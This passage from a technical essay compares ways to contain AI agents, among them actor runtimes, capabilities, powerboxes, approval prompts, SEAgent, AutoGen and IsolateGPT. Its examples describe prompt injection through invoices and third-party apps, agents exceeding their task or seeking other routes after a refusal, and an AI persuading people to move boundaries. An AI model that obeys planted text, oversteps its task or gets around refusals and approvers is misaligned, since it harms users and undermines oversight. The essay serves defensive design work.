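Silverlock would use logs to adjust templates, and a person would review each change. Unused permissions could be removed, though some may be there for rare emergencies. Repeated failures caused by a missing permission might justify adding it, but an attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine. Keeping the templates up to date takes ongoing work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing its coding agent as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

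### The user picks the invoice

CapDesk's "open" window, which gives a program access to the file the user selects, is an example of the powerbox pattern. A powerbox is a trusted program that can reach everything the user can. For the invoice, it could work like this:

1. The agent asks the powerbox for an invoice.
2. The powerbox shows the user their inbox in a window that the agent can't see or control.
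3. The user clicks on an email.
4. The powerbox gives the agent the address of that email and nothing else.

The payment could work the same way. The user picks the supplier from their contacts, and the powerbox returns an address that allows one payment to the account on file. A false account number on the invoice would then have no effect.

When a user selects the invoice from a list of emails, that click also gives the agent access to it. Users are less likely to click out of habit because the list has no "yes" button.

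A powerbox relies on the user to pick the email, but the user may have asked an agent precisely to avoid opening the inbox. The words "the invoice in my inbox" describe an email without selecting one. If a language model selects it, the model has to read the inbox first and may choose a fake. A powerbox also can't help with an agent that works overnight, and somebody with 200 invoices won't want to click on each one. It works best when the user would have selected the resource anyway.

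### When the agent asks for approval

With most commercial agents, the agent chooses an action and the user approves it. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five such products and found that they mostly relied on frequent prompts, on a language model that reviewed actions with little user control, or sometimes on both. When the Claude chatbot was set to "Needs approval", it still created an email draft without asking.

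Frequent prompts lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also tested whether people would refuse a dangerous one. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Overall, 13.6% of the testers refused it. The rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. A model that reviewed the same commands blocked 89% of them.

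Anthropic sells the product and built the reviewing model. The testers had none of their own files at risk, and people may take more care when they do. But *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

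Asking people to write rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

| How people gave permission | Prompts per person | Actions beyond the task that they or the system blocked |
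|---|---|---|
| They approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model approved some actions and referred the rest to them | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| They wrote four rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant asked about an action beyond the task, the people who had written rules approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% for people who were asked to approve every action. The reason for the difference is unclear. Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group separately, so people weren't assigned to the groups entirely at random, and some may have approved because they wanted the lounge pass.

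Asking users fewer questions, each about a bigger decision, may work better. For the invoice, the user would get one question showing the supplier, the amount and the account, instead of separate questions about opening the email, reading the attachment and calling the payment tool. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents and 3% of individual permission requests. Some of that gap may not be due to attention, since people can dislike a plan for reasons that don't apply to a single command.

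### Passing on part of what one holds

A parent agent can give its sub-agents less access than it has itself. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) proposes adding this kind of delegation to A2A, a protocol that lets agents communicate. An agent summarising quarterly reports would ask for a few minutes of read access to one folder, and could give a sub-agent access to a single file in it. If a report contained a planted instruction to delete everything, the agent could not carry it out, because it would have no capability for deleting.

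For the invoice, the planner could create a reader agent that holds only the address of the email, and a payer agent that can make one payment of up to €500 to one supplier. Neither agent can have more access than the planner had. Text planted in the email could mislead the reader agent, but that agent cannot pay anyone.

But the planner still chooses the supplier based on what the reader reports. If the report is false, the planner may create an address that permits only a payment to the fraudster. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that a language model shouldn't be trusted to weaken its own powers before passing them on, and that software outside the agent should make that choice. Delegation reliably limits the most access an agent can receive, but it is a much less reliable way to find the least access the agent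 needs. Somebody else also still has to choose what the first agent in the chain gets.

### A model derives the policy from the task

The software outside the agent could be a model, as long as it works from the user's request before anything untrusted reaches it. Noyan tested this on 100 requests to a fictional company with 15 kinds of permission. A small model trained for the job and the general-purpose Claude Haiku 4.5 each predicted which permissions each request needed.

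| Model | Requests with a permission too many | Requests with a permission missing |
|---|---|---|
| Small trained model | 23% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |

Before the experiment, Noyan set a standard for real use whose criteria included missing a permission in fewer than 10% of requests. Neither model met the standard at any setting tested. A missing permission stops the work or produces another prompt, while an extra permission is one an attacker can use.

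*ceLLMate* (2025) reports better results for agents that use web browsers. Leading models chose the right policies for a task more than 94% of the time. Their job was easier because the researchers had already written policies for each website, and the models only had to select among them.

For the invoice request, a model might correctly predict that the agent needs "read email" and "make payment", but those permissions still let it read the whole inbox and pay anyone. A finer rule could check the details of each action. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives the example of "transfer $100 to Bob", where Bob is the user's son but a new colleague may have the same name. The paper's rule requires confirmation unless the recipient is a verified family member. An office could similarly require confirmation unless the account on the invoice matches the supplier's record.

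Models can also write such rules, but the rules have gaps. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1, now an old model, write safety rules for robots. Of what the rules flagged, 95.56% was hazardous, but the rules caught only 70.96% of the hazards. Labelling tools is also error-prone. In a separate test by Yan, a model sorted tools into categories, and a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered.

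*ActGov* (2026) limits the damage from bad drafts by checking policies before they are used. A model proposes the policies, and a solver (a program that checks logical statements) approves a set of them only if it preserves the security properties someone has defined. The solver would reject a draft that let the invoice agent email bank details to strangers, but only if one of those properties forbids it.

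### Rules attached to identities

So far, the agent's permission has come from the addresses it holds. Most companies instead keep central rules about who may do what. The payment service checks who is calling, looks up "accounts agent" in a list and finds that it may pay suppliers.

The same table could describe both arrangements at any one moment, but Miller and colleagues call it a myth that the two are equivalent. The arrangements change differently, since an address spreads only through actors that hold it, while anyone who controls a list can add a name to it. They also differ in what a request carries. A list shows that the accounts agent may pay suppliers in general, but not whether a particular payment belongs to the job somebody gave the agent. Hardy's compiler overwrote the billing file because the same information was missing.

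Central rules have advantages, though. An administrator can read them in one place and can withdraw an agent's access without finding every actor that holds a copy of an address. A single rule can also cover the whole company, such as "no agent may email payroll data".

Neither method easily handles an agent that several people share. In Silverlock's example, Alice is allowed to see revenue figures but Bob isn't. The agent summarises a discussion using a source that only Alice can read, and then Bob asks it a question. Giving the agent only the access that both people have would stop it from leaking that source to Bob, but would make it less useful to Alice. Silverlock doubts that anyone can yet build a complete solution. Even a phrase like "my inbox" is ambiguous when the agent works for both of them.

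### SEAgent's central rules

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* presents SEAgent, the main rival to an approach based on addresses. It uses mandatory access control, which means that central rules apply whatever permissions the agents have or pass to one another. It works in four steps:

1. Someone labels every tool by what it acts on, what it does, how sensitive it is, and how private and trustworthy its results are. Agents and databases get similar but shorter labels.
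2. While the agents work, SEAgent draws a graph of which agent, tool or database has sent information to which.
3. Before each tool call, it compares the graph with its policies. One policy blocks any path from untrusted outside data to a tool that makes changes of moderate or high sensitivity.
4. The matching policy allows the call, blocks it or asks the user. If none matches, SEAgent allows the call.

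The graph lets SEAgent catch some confused deputies. In one test, a web-browsing agent from an untrusted source asked a trusted agent to unlock the front door. The trusted agent was allowed to unlock it, but SEAgent blocked the call because the path began at an untrusted agent.

SEAgent stopped every attack on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, where attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time without a defence. It also stopped every attack on a second benchmark, where some kinds of attack had succeeded up to 80% of the time. The evidence on confused deputies is much more limited because it comes from a case study.

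SEAgent's measured drawbacks were modest. It wrongly blocked two of 214 ordinary tasks. With its memory component switched on, the share of correct tool calls fell from 72.97% to 68.29%, and token use rose by about a third. In longer conversations among several agents, the memory component cut token use by 32% to 39%, although the researchers switched off the policies for that test. Checking the policies took a few milliseconds.

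The invoice would be harder to handle. An email from a supplier is untrusted outside data and a payment is a sensitive change, so SEAgent's standard policy would block the payment the user asked for. The two wrongly blocked tasks followed the same pattern, with the agent looking something up on Wikipedia and then trying to record health data or book an appointment. The paper suggests labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but then anyone who edits Wikipedia could influence what the agent does. Labelling the inbox as trusted would let fraudsters do the same by email. The labels also stay fixed while the agents work, so an invoice that someone has checked would have the same label as an unchecked one.

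### Using both

An office could combine addresses with central rules. The runtime would first check whether the agent holds the address, and the central rules would then check whether this use of it is acceptable. SEAgent allows whatever its policies don't cover, but that would matter less because an agent can't make a call without the address. The central rules would catch some harmful uses of addresses that the agent rightly holds. For the invoice, the agent would hold an address that allows payments only to known suppliers, and a central rule would require a person's approval when the account number came from an email.

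SEAgent and an actor system also need much the same infrastructure. SEAgent has to monitor every message to build its graph, and an actor runtime already delivers those messages.

Noyan tested a related combination of central limits for each department and the model that predicts each task's permissions. The limits alone removed 27.9% of the exposure that came from giving every agent every permission, with riskier permissions counting for more. Adding the model raised this to 84.4%, though that figure also counts permissions the model wrongly removed. A third layer, which prohibited certain combinations of permissions, added no measurable benefit. When Noyan tested this layer without the model, it cut exposure by 11.5% to 13.6% in three departments but blocked 6% to 31% of their legitimate tasks.

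Those prohibitions applied before a task began, so they blocked agents that might misuse two permissions together. Rules that track the data, as SEAgent's do, should block fewer harmless tasks, because they act only when information moves from one tool to the other. Nobody has yet measured whether they do so in an actor system.

### Are narrowly limited agents still useful?

People want general-purpose agents because they can deal with things nobody planned for, but whoever grants an agent permissions has to predict some of what it will need. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) warns that restricting an agent's scope may make it less usable. It describes granting permissions only while a task needs them as an open research problem. This is particularly difficult for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from an inbox every day, because the agent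 would need the same permissions again each time.

The Forum also describes a rule for risky uses that no agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The invoice job seems to need all three, so a company following this rule would have to divide it among several agents or leave part of it to a person.

A narrow grant does little to hinder an agent that is good at working within it. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) trained an agent to use only the access each task required. Its task success rose to 99.27% while its use of unnecessary authority fell. On families of tasks absent from its training, it finished all 1,020 runs safely, compared with 689 for the untrained version. But the full results are for the best of three trained versions. The other two finished about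 86% of routine tasks safely, compared with 97.63% for the best. The paper also suggests that its tasks lacked variety, which is a serious limitation when the concern is that an agent will need access nobody anticipated.

Whether an agent's access stays narrow depends largely on how easily it can get more when it needs to. If the invoice agent finds a link instead of an attachment, the system could ask the user to approve one visit to that site, which would take a few seconds. If the only remedy is a support ticket, people will give the agent broad access from the start. Developers also have to plan for an agent that doesn't wait for access. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. This persistence is useful when a website is down, but it makes a single forgotten address much more dangerous.

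Narrow grants also don't prevent all unwanted behaviour. The practitioners in that study complained of agents that did more than they had asked while staying within their permissions. An invoice agent with a payment address limited to known suppliers could find three other unpaid invoices in the inbox and pay those too.

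## Has the actor model been used to contain AI agents?

Several agent systems use actors, but the best-known ones adopted them to handle more work and survive crashes. A few newer projects use actors to try to limit what an agent can reach, but most are demonstrations or early releases. The best measurements come from IsolateGPT, which is structured like an actor system, though its designers don't call it one.

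### AutoGen's move to actors

Microsoft released AutoGen, its open-source framework for groups of AI agents, in autumn 2023. Developers liked its ready-made agents but found larger groups hard to debug and scale. As Bansal explained in *AutoGen v0.4*, Microsoft experimented with other architectures in early 2024 and ended up with the actor model. Microsoft released the redesigned version in January 2025, and its *AutoGen reimagined* (2025) calls the framework's lowest layer an "event-driven actor framework".

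Microsoft's *New AutoGen Architecture Preview* gives four reasons for the change. Developers could combine agents written in different languages, mix fixed workflows with ones that react to events, debug more easily, and spread agents across many machines. It doesn't list containing a misled or hostile agent as a reason.

The debugging argument comes closest to containment. In the new design, one central component delivers the messages, so developers can watch what every agent sends. That component would also be a good place to enforce the locality rule, and Microsoft's *Agent and Agent Runtime* makes the runtime responsible for enforcing "security boundaries". But AutoGen as it stands can't enforce the locality rule, because any agent's code can write addresses.

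An address in AutoGen is an agent ID with two parts, a type and a key. If the office ran on AutoGen, the planner would contact the mail sender like this:

1. Before the system starts, a developer registers the type "mail_sender" together with a factory function, which is code that makes a mail sender.
2. The planner's code sends a message to the ID made up of "mail_sender" and "default".
3. If no agent with that ID exists, the runtime uses the factory function to create one.
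4. The runtime passes the message to the piece of code that the developer wrote for that kind of message.

The planner can make the ID in the second step itself, without being given it. Microsoft describes the ID as the agent's "address" and supplies a function that turns ordinary text into an ID. Any of the seven components whose code can call the runtime could therefore make the payment service's ID, which raises the number of possible links from 22 back to 42.

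The third step breaks the rule about creating actors. Under the 1977 laws, a new actor can start only with addresses available in the event that created it. In AutoGen, the factory function determines what a new agent starts with. The planner could message a payment agent that doesn't exist yet, and the runtime would create one with payment tools that the planner never held. An auditor can make this fit the laws by counting the factory as an actor that already had those tools, but then every agent in the system holds the factory's address.

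Long random keys would keep an outsider from reaching an existing payment agent and its stored data, but someone who guessed a wrong key would still get a new payment agent, usually with the same tools.

AutoGen's standard runtime keeps all agents in one process, according to Microsoft's *Agent Runtime Environments*, so code in one agent may be able to read another's data directly. A second runtime, which Microsoft describes as experimental, can spread agents over several machines, with a central host that passes messages between them.

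As in Erlang, these gaps matter most when an attacker controls an agent's code.

### Publishing to a topic

Hewitt and Baker's laws rule out broadcasting, but AutoGen has it built in. According to Microsoft's *Topic and Subscription*, an agent can publish a message to a topic without supplying any recipient's ID, and the runtime delivers it to every agent that subscribes to the topic.

Suppose the accounts agent subscribes to a topic called "deliveries", and the planner publishes "goods received" to that topic after checking a delivery. When the message arrives, the accounts agent becomes the target of a new event. But the planner didn't hold the accounts agent's address, hadn't just received it and hadn't just created the agent. The accounts agent was therefore not a participant in the planner's event, so Hewitt and Baker's first condition fails. The colour proof also fails, because the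 planner has contacted an agent in a different group.

A topic fits the laws if we model it as an actor that forwards messages to its subscribers. The planner then contacts the topic, and the topic contacts the accounts agent. But this doesn't restore the separation, because any agent's code can write a topic's name, so every agent could publish to every topic. To get a useful bound, the runtime would have to treat topics as unforgeable addresses and let the planner publish only to topics that someone had given it.

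Hewitt and Baker's objection to broadcasting doesn't apply to publishing to a topic, because the runtime's list of subscriptions specifies the recipients. But that list is a central record, which Hewitt's model doesn't have.

Topics can also divide agents into what Microsoft calls silos. A topic has a type and a source, and the source usually becomes the key of the agent that receives the message. In Microsoft's example, each issue reported on GitHub gets its own copy of a triage agent, which the runtime creates when the first message about that issue arrives. An accountancy firm could similarly have one agent for each client.

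This keeps the clients' data apart as long as every sender writes the right source. An agent that writes "client-18" instead of "client-17" reaches the wrong client's agent. So the silos protect against mixing up data in normal use, but they don't stop code written to reach another client's agent.

AutoGen's ready-made teams broadcast messages more simply. According to Microsoft, every participant receives every message, including the members of any team nested inside another. If the web reader in such a team repeats a planted sentence, the sentence reaches every other language model in one step. In experiments by Triedman and colleagues, attacks on AutoGen teams succeeded without breaking the runtime.

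### What became of AutoGen

Microsoft (2025) announced a successor to AutoGen, Microsoft Agent Framework, on 1 October 2025, less than nine months after the release of AutoGen 0.4. The new framework combines AutoGen with Semantic Kernel, another Microsoft toolkit. In Microsoft's *AutoGen Update*, the maintainer Eric Zhu said AutoGen would get critical fixes and security patches but no significant new features. Microsoft's *AutoGen* project page now describes it as in "maintenance mode" and managed by the community. Microsoft (2026) released version 1.0 of the new framework on 3 April 2026 and called it production-ready.

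The successor's main design is a graph rather than the actor model. A developer connects "executors", which may be AI agents or ordinary functions, with edges that carry messages.

| | AutoGen 0.4 | Microsoft Agent Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who can receive a message | Any agent whose ID the sender writes, and any subscriber to a topic | Executors at the other end of an edge |
| When a recipient acts | When the message arrives | In the next round, after everything in the current round has finished |
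| Where a standard agent's conversation history is | Inside the agent | In a separate session object that the application supplies |
| Where agents run | In one process, or in several with the experimental runtime | In one process, with more planned |

Microsoft's *Workflow Builder & Execution* calls the rounds supersteps. Suppose the planner contacts the calendar and the web reader in the same round. The calendar answers in one second and the web reader takes 40, so any step that follows the calendar has to wait the full 40 seconds. In return, the same input always produces the same order of execution, and the system can save its state safely between rounds. The actor model lets the step after the calendar start immediately but guarantees neither.

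An optional extension retains some of the actor model. Microsoft uses it to run agents as "durable entities", which are similar to grains in Orleans. According to Microsoft's documentation, each agent session keeps its state through crashes and restarts. The reasons for this design are again persistence and scale.

Even in AutoGen, many agents were not quite actors. Its simpler layer, AgentChat, let application code create agents directly, outside the runtime's control. When one such agent used another as a tool, Microsoft told developers to turn off simultaneous tool calls, because two calls to the same agent could interfere with each other. With proper actors, this warning would be unnecessary because the second call would wait in the agent's mailbox.

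AutoGen's successor is arguably better than AutoGen was at limiting direct contact. If a developer draws ten edges for the office's requests and replies, the workflow will still have ten after a year of messages. An actor system that enforced the locality rule could grow to 22 links, because actors can introduce one another. Before the workflow starts, the software also checks that each edge connects executors with compatible message types.

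Fixed edges take away some of the flexibility that made actors attractive. The planner can't connect the web reader to the file store for one long contract unless the developer foresaw the need. Fixed edges also don't stop indirect influence. The web reader can still mislead the planner, and two executors with no edge between them may affect each other because executors can store values that others in the same workflow read.

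Developers can add their own checks on each tool call. Microsoft's migration guide includes an example, a few lines of code that block any call containing the word "password". This check sits where a guardian would go, but it would miss a real password sent without that word. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) describes a separate open-source project for securing agents while they run, so the company has treated control of agents more as something added to its frameworks than as a result of how they are structured.

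### Amazon's advice about "and"

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advises developers in its 2026 guidance *AGENTREL01-BP03 Design specialized agents following actor model principles* to give each agent one job and its own state, and to have agents communicate through explicit messages rather than shared memory. AWS says that this keeps failures contained, that small agents are easier to test, and that a team can scale or replace one agent without disturbing the rest.

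Under the guidance's quick test, a developer should be able to describe an agent's job in one sentence without using the word "and". An agent that "reads supplier emails and pays invoices" fails, and splitting it in two would keep the part that reads strangers' text away from the payment tool. But an agent that "pays invoices" passes even if it can pay any amount to anyone.

AWS also writes that the actor model "is a discipline, not a runtime feature". Relying on developers' discipline is reasonable for containing crashes, but it doesn't limit which other actors an agent can communicate with once someone takes it over.

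AWS recommends real barriers as well as discipline. Its managed service runs each agent in its own microVM (a small virtual machine), and developers give each agent a role that lists what it may use. These permissions are attached to identities, not addresses. AWS also suggests making agents "discoverable" as tools for other agents, so one agent may find another without an introduction, but the roles determine whether it can then do anything.

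### Giving each agent its own sandbox

Theater and agentOS go further than AutoGen by putting each actor in a sandbox. In Theater's *Actor Model & Supervision for AI Agents*, every agent is a separate WebAssembly program with private state and a mailbox. Agents affect each other only through immutable messages. Parent agents supervise their children, as in Erlang.

Theater's sandbox fixes the biggest weakness of AutoGen's standard runtime, because an agent's code can't directly read another agent's data. The design also allows each agent to receive only the capabilities it needs. How well that limits which agents it can contact depends on how hard their addresses are to obtain. Theater gives each agent a unique identifier, but a unique identifier can still be easy to copy or guess. If an agent can send messages to any identifier it can write down, the sandbox protects the payment service's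 memory but doesn't stop any agent from sending the service requests.

All of Theater's agents currently run inside one process. Each WebAssembly program is separate from the others, but a flaw in the software that runs them could expose them all. Theater presents this isolation as a design feature and reports no attacks or measurements.

agentOS, from the company Rivet, concentrates on what an agent's code can do to the computer it runs on. Rivet's *Security Model* describes an isolated environment for each actor, built from WebAssembly and V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Rivet treats all the code inside as untrusted. The environment provides:

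- a file system of its own, with no access to the host's files unless a developer connects them;
- no direct network access, so every outgoing request passes through the host;
- limits on memory and processing time.

The second of these matters most for the office, because a developer can use it to block the web reader from the payment service's web address. The host can also call the language model for the agent, so the agent never holds the secret key used to pay for those calls.

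The developer still has to secure the host, check who is connecting and choose suitable permissions. If the developer allows requests to any site, the web reader can still leak data in the web addresses it requests. Rivet has described agentOS as a beta still under security review, so its list of guarantees describes what the design is meant to do.

A similar arrangement is possible without actors. *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)* (Perot and Chen, 2026) sets up three different agents, each with its own model and its own sandbox. The sandboxes use gVisor, which puts a layer of software between a program and the operating system. The agents communicate through a chat server that also runs in a sandbox.

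This gives strong protection against one agent tampering with another's files or memory, but none against persuasion, because the agents are meant to read what the others write. The agents also share a model server, so one agent's heavy use might slow down another's replies. A shared resource like this can become a covert channel.

### Handing out capabilities and budgets

The Endo Familiar demonstration is the most closely connected to Miller's model. Endo credits Miller's decades of work, from E to Secure ECMAScript (now called Hardened JavaScript), as the basis of its technology. A system built on this work could have the unforgeable addresses that AutoGen lacks.

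The limits of Hardened JavaScript would still apply, and an agent could still become a confused deputy. A demonstration can show that people can build and use such a system, but measuring how often it fails requires a trial with real attacks.

Alan Dipert's January 2026 design adds budgets to actors with capabilities. These budgets would limit a whole group only if each helper's share came out of its parent's budget, as with the planner's dollar.

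Axocoatl's *Agents* describes each agent as an actor with a mailbox, a memory and a token budget. A supervisor restarts the agent after a crash. The sample settings allow 8,000 tokens for a job and 4,000 for one call to the model, but they set the policy for going over budget to "warn". An agent with that setting would presumably get a warning and continue, which might help a developer notice a problem but wouldn't stop an agent that ran out of control overnight.

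### IsolateGPT

In *ISOLATEGPT*, Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) built and tested a system for assistants, such as ChatGPT, that let people install third-party apps. Ordinarily, one language model reads all the apps' descriptions, the user's past conversations and whatever the apps send back. So if the user wants the cheapest ride, one ride-hailing app can include an instruction to the model to raise the other company's fare.

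The shared model can also cause trouble when nobody is attacking it. A fiction-writing app may include instructions to be imaginative, and a symptom checker may include instructions to be objective. If the model mixes up these instructions, the user could get imaginative medical advice. The model might also give a travel app the personal details that the user supplied for a doctor's appointment, because both apps request "personal data".

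IsolateGPT gives each app its own process, its own instance of a language model and its own memory. Wu and colleagues call this a spoke. Spokes can't contact each other and have to go through a central hub. Suppose the user asks to email someone the annual report, which is in their cloud storage:

1. A language model in the hub reads the request and predicts that the job needs the email app, with some help from the storage app.
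2. The hub starts the email app's spoke and gives it the request.
3. The email app's model works out that it needs a file. Ordinary code in the spoke asks the hub for an app that can fetch files.
4. The hub replies with the exact format that a request and an answer must have.
5. The email spoke sends its request to the hub, which passes it to the storage app and returns the file.
6. The email app asks the user before sending anything.

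The user has to approve four things: the email app's call for help, its request, the storage app's answer and finally the email. Fewer approvals are needed if the user has already saved a permission. Each approval screen also shows whether the request fits the plan the hub made at the start.

A spoke is much like an actor, with private state and no way to act on others except through messages. The hub does the job of the gateway by giving apps temporary identifiers, so that they can't invent connections, and by dropping messages in the wrong format. But the hub and the user decide on each exchange, and apps don't gain access by receiving addresses from one another, so the structure is closer to central rules than to Miller's capabilities.

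To test this, Wu and colleagues built a second system, VanillaGPT, in which the apps share one environment. They used attacks from an existing benchmark and their own case studies, in which an app tried to change another's behaviour or steal data from another app or the system. They also tested accidental problems, such as the muddled medical advice. They report that IsolateGPT protected against the attacks and the accidents.

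They then gave both systems ordinary tasks that needed no app, one app, several apps or several apps working together. IsolateGPT matched VanillaGPT on all of them. It was slower because of the additional steps, but the overhead was under 30% for 75.73% of the requests.

These results are encouraging, particularly the lack of any loss on ordinary tasks, but the protection depends partly on users. Wu and colleagues' design has users check free-text messages between apps, because no automatic method reliably detects malicious instructions. If a user approves a message with an instruction hidden in it, the instruction gets across, and most people in Anthropic's test of approval prompts let a dangerous command through. According to Beth Miller, in *Traditional computer security principles can help develop secure agentic systems*, Wu's colleague Umar Iqbal made the broader claim that malicious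 instructions cannot cross the isolated boundaries.

In the fare comparison, the two ride-hailing apps don't need to contact each other, so IsolateGPT keeps them apart, and neither can interfere while the other works out a fare. A fresh language model then compares their answers. This is another possible weak point, because the model reads both answers and text hidden in one might affect how it reads the other. Requiring each app to return only a number would prevent this.

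The hub also includes a language model in the trusted part of the system. Wu and colleagues consider its plans hard to manipulate because it works from the user's request, reviewed descriptions of the apps and checked data. An attacker who got a misleading description past the review could influence the plan. The design doesn't cover attacks that stay within one app, so a malicious email could still take over the email app and use it to do anything the user allows that app to do.

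### What nobody has compared

Wu and colleagues' experiment compares IsolateGPT with a system that has no isolation, but the two differ in several ways. IsolateGPT uses separate processes, separate models and a plan made in advance, and it has the user approve messages. The results don't show how much each of these contributed.

Neither system is an actor system in the full sense. Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison of the same AI agents in an actor system and in another kind of system. Triedman and colleagues attacked AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, but those frameworks differ in their prompts, their agents and how they choose which agent acts next. If one resisted an attack better, the experiment couldn't show whether the way it handles messages was the reason.

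A fair test would use the same models, tools, tasks and attacks in two systems, one that lets agents contact anything they can name and one that enforces the locality rule. The experimenters could then compare successful attacks, completed tasks and cost. They would need some attacks that go through permitted messages and some that try to reach a forbidden address. If the runtime works, the connectivity proof already predicts what happens when an attack tries to reach a forbidden address. It is harder to predict how much damage attacks through permitted messages could still do, and how much useful work the agents would lose under the locality rule.

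### Cooperation across boundaries

Allison Duettmann, Mark Miller and Christine Peterson make a much broader proposal, which is to treat AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, as a problem of secure cooperation between people and AI systems. They start from the idea that human societies already depend on respect for boundaries, through rules against violence and through informed consent. Programs can similarly rely on boundaries that keep one object from reading or changing another's data.

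Duettmann, Miller and Peterson compare a request in an object-capability system to sending a parcel. If a customer lets the courier into the house to collect it, the courier might steal something else. If the customer hands over only the parcel, the worst outcome is that it gets lost or damaged. The courier can pass it on to a driver without needing anything more from the customer. In software, the parcel is an address sent with a request, and the receiving object's own code determines how it responds. They think of this as something like consent.

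They also hope that boundaries would let each side improve on its own. A courier company can change its routes without asking its customers, as long as it still accepts parcels the same way. Many specialists, human and artificial, could then combine what they know without any of them needing to control the whole system. Macmillan-Scott, Gavenčiak and colleagues similarly argue for building systems from many agents with deliberately limited abilities and budgets, in addition to making individual agents more capable.

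The idea is attractive because it doesn't need anyone to write down all human values first. A customer and a courier can want different things and still cooperate safely. The idea also resembles Hewitt's society of experts.

However, capabilities support only the first of the proposal's two claims, that software can force an AI system to stay within limits even if the system tries to exceed them. The second claim is that AI systems might learn to recognise and respect the boundaries people care about. A runtime can keep the planner from contacting the payment service, but teaching the planner to respect the manager's privacy would require training or some other method.

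Many human boundaries also have no runtime to enforce them. A program can reject any message in the wrong format, but a person can't read an email and then decide not to have been influenced by it. If the planner persuades the manager to approve a payment, the software will accept the approval. Whether the manager really consented depends on what the planner told them and what it left out.

Duettmann, Miller and Peterson leave open how to extend the mathematical work on boundaries to things like spoken consent and an administrator's login. They also expect the boundaries between people and AI systems to keep changing in ways nobody can yet foresee, so today's arrangements would only set the starting conditions. Whoever sets those conditions still has to decide who may change them later, and an AI system could get past a boundary by persuading people to move it.
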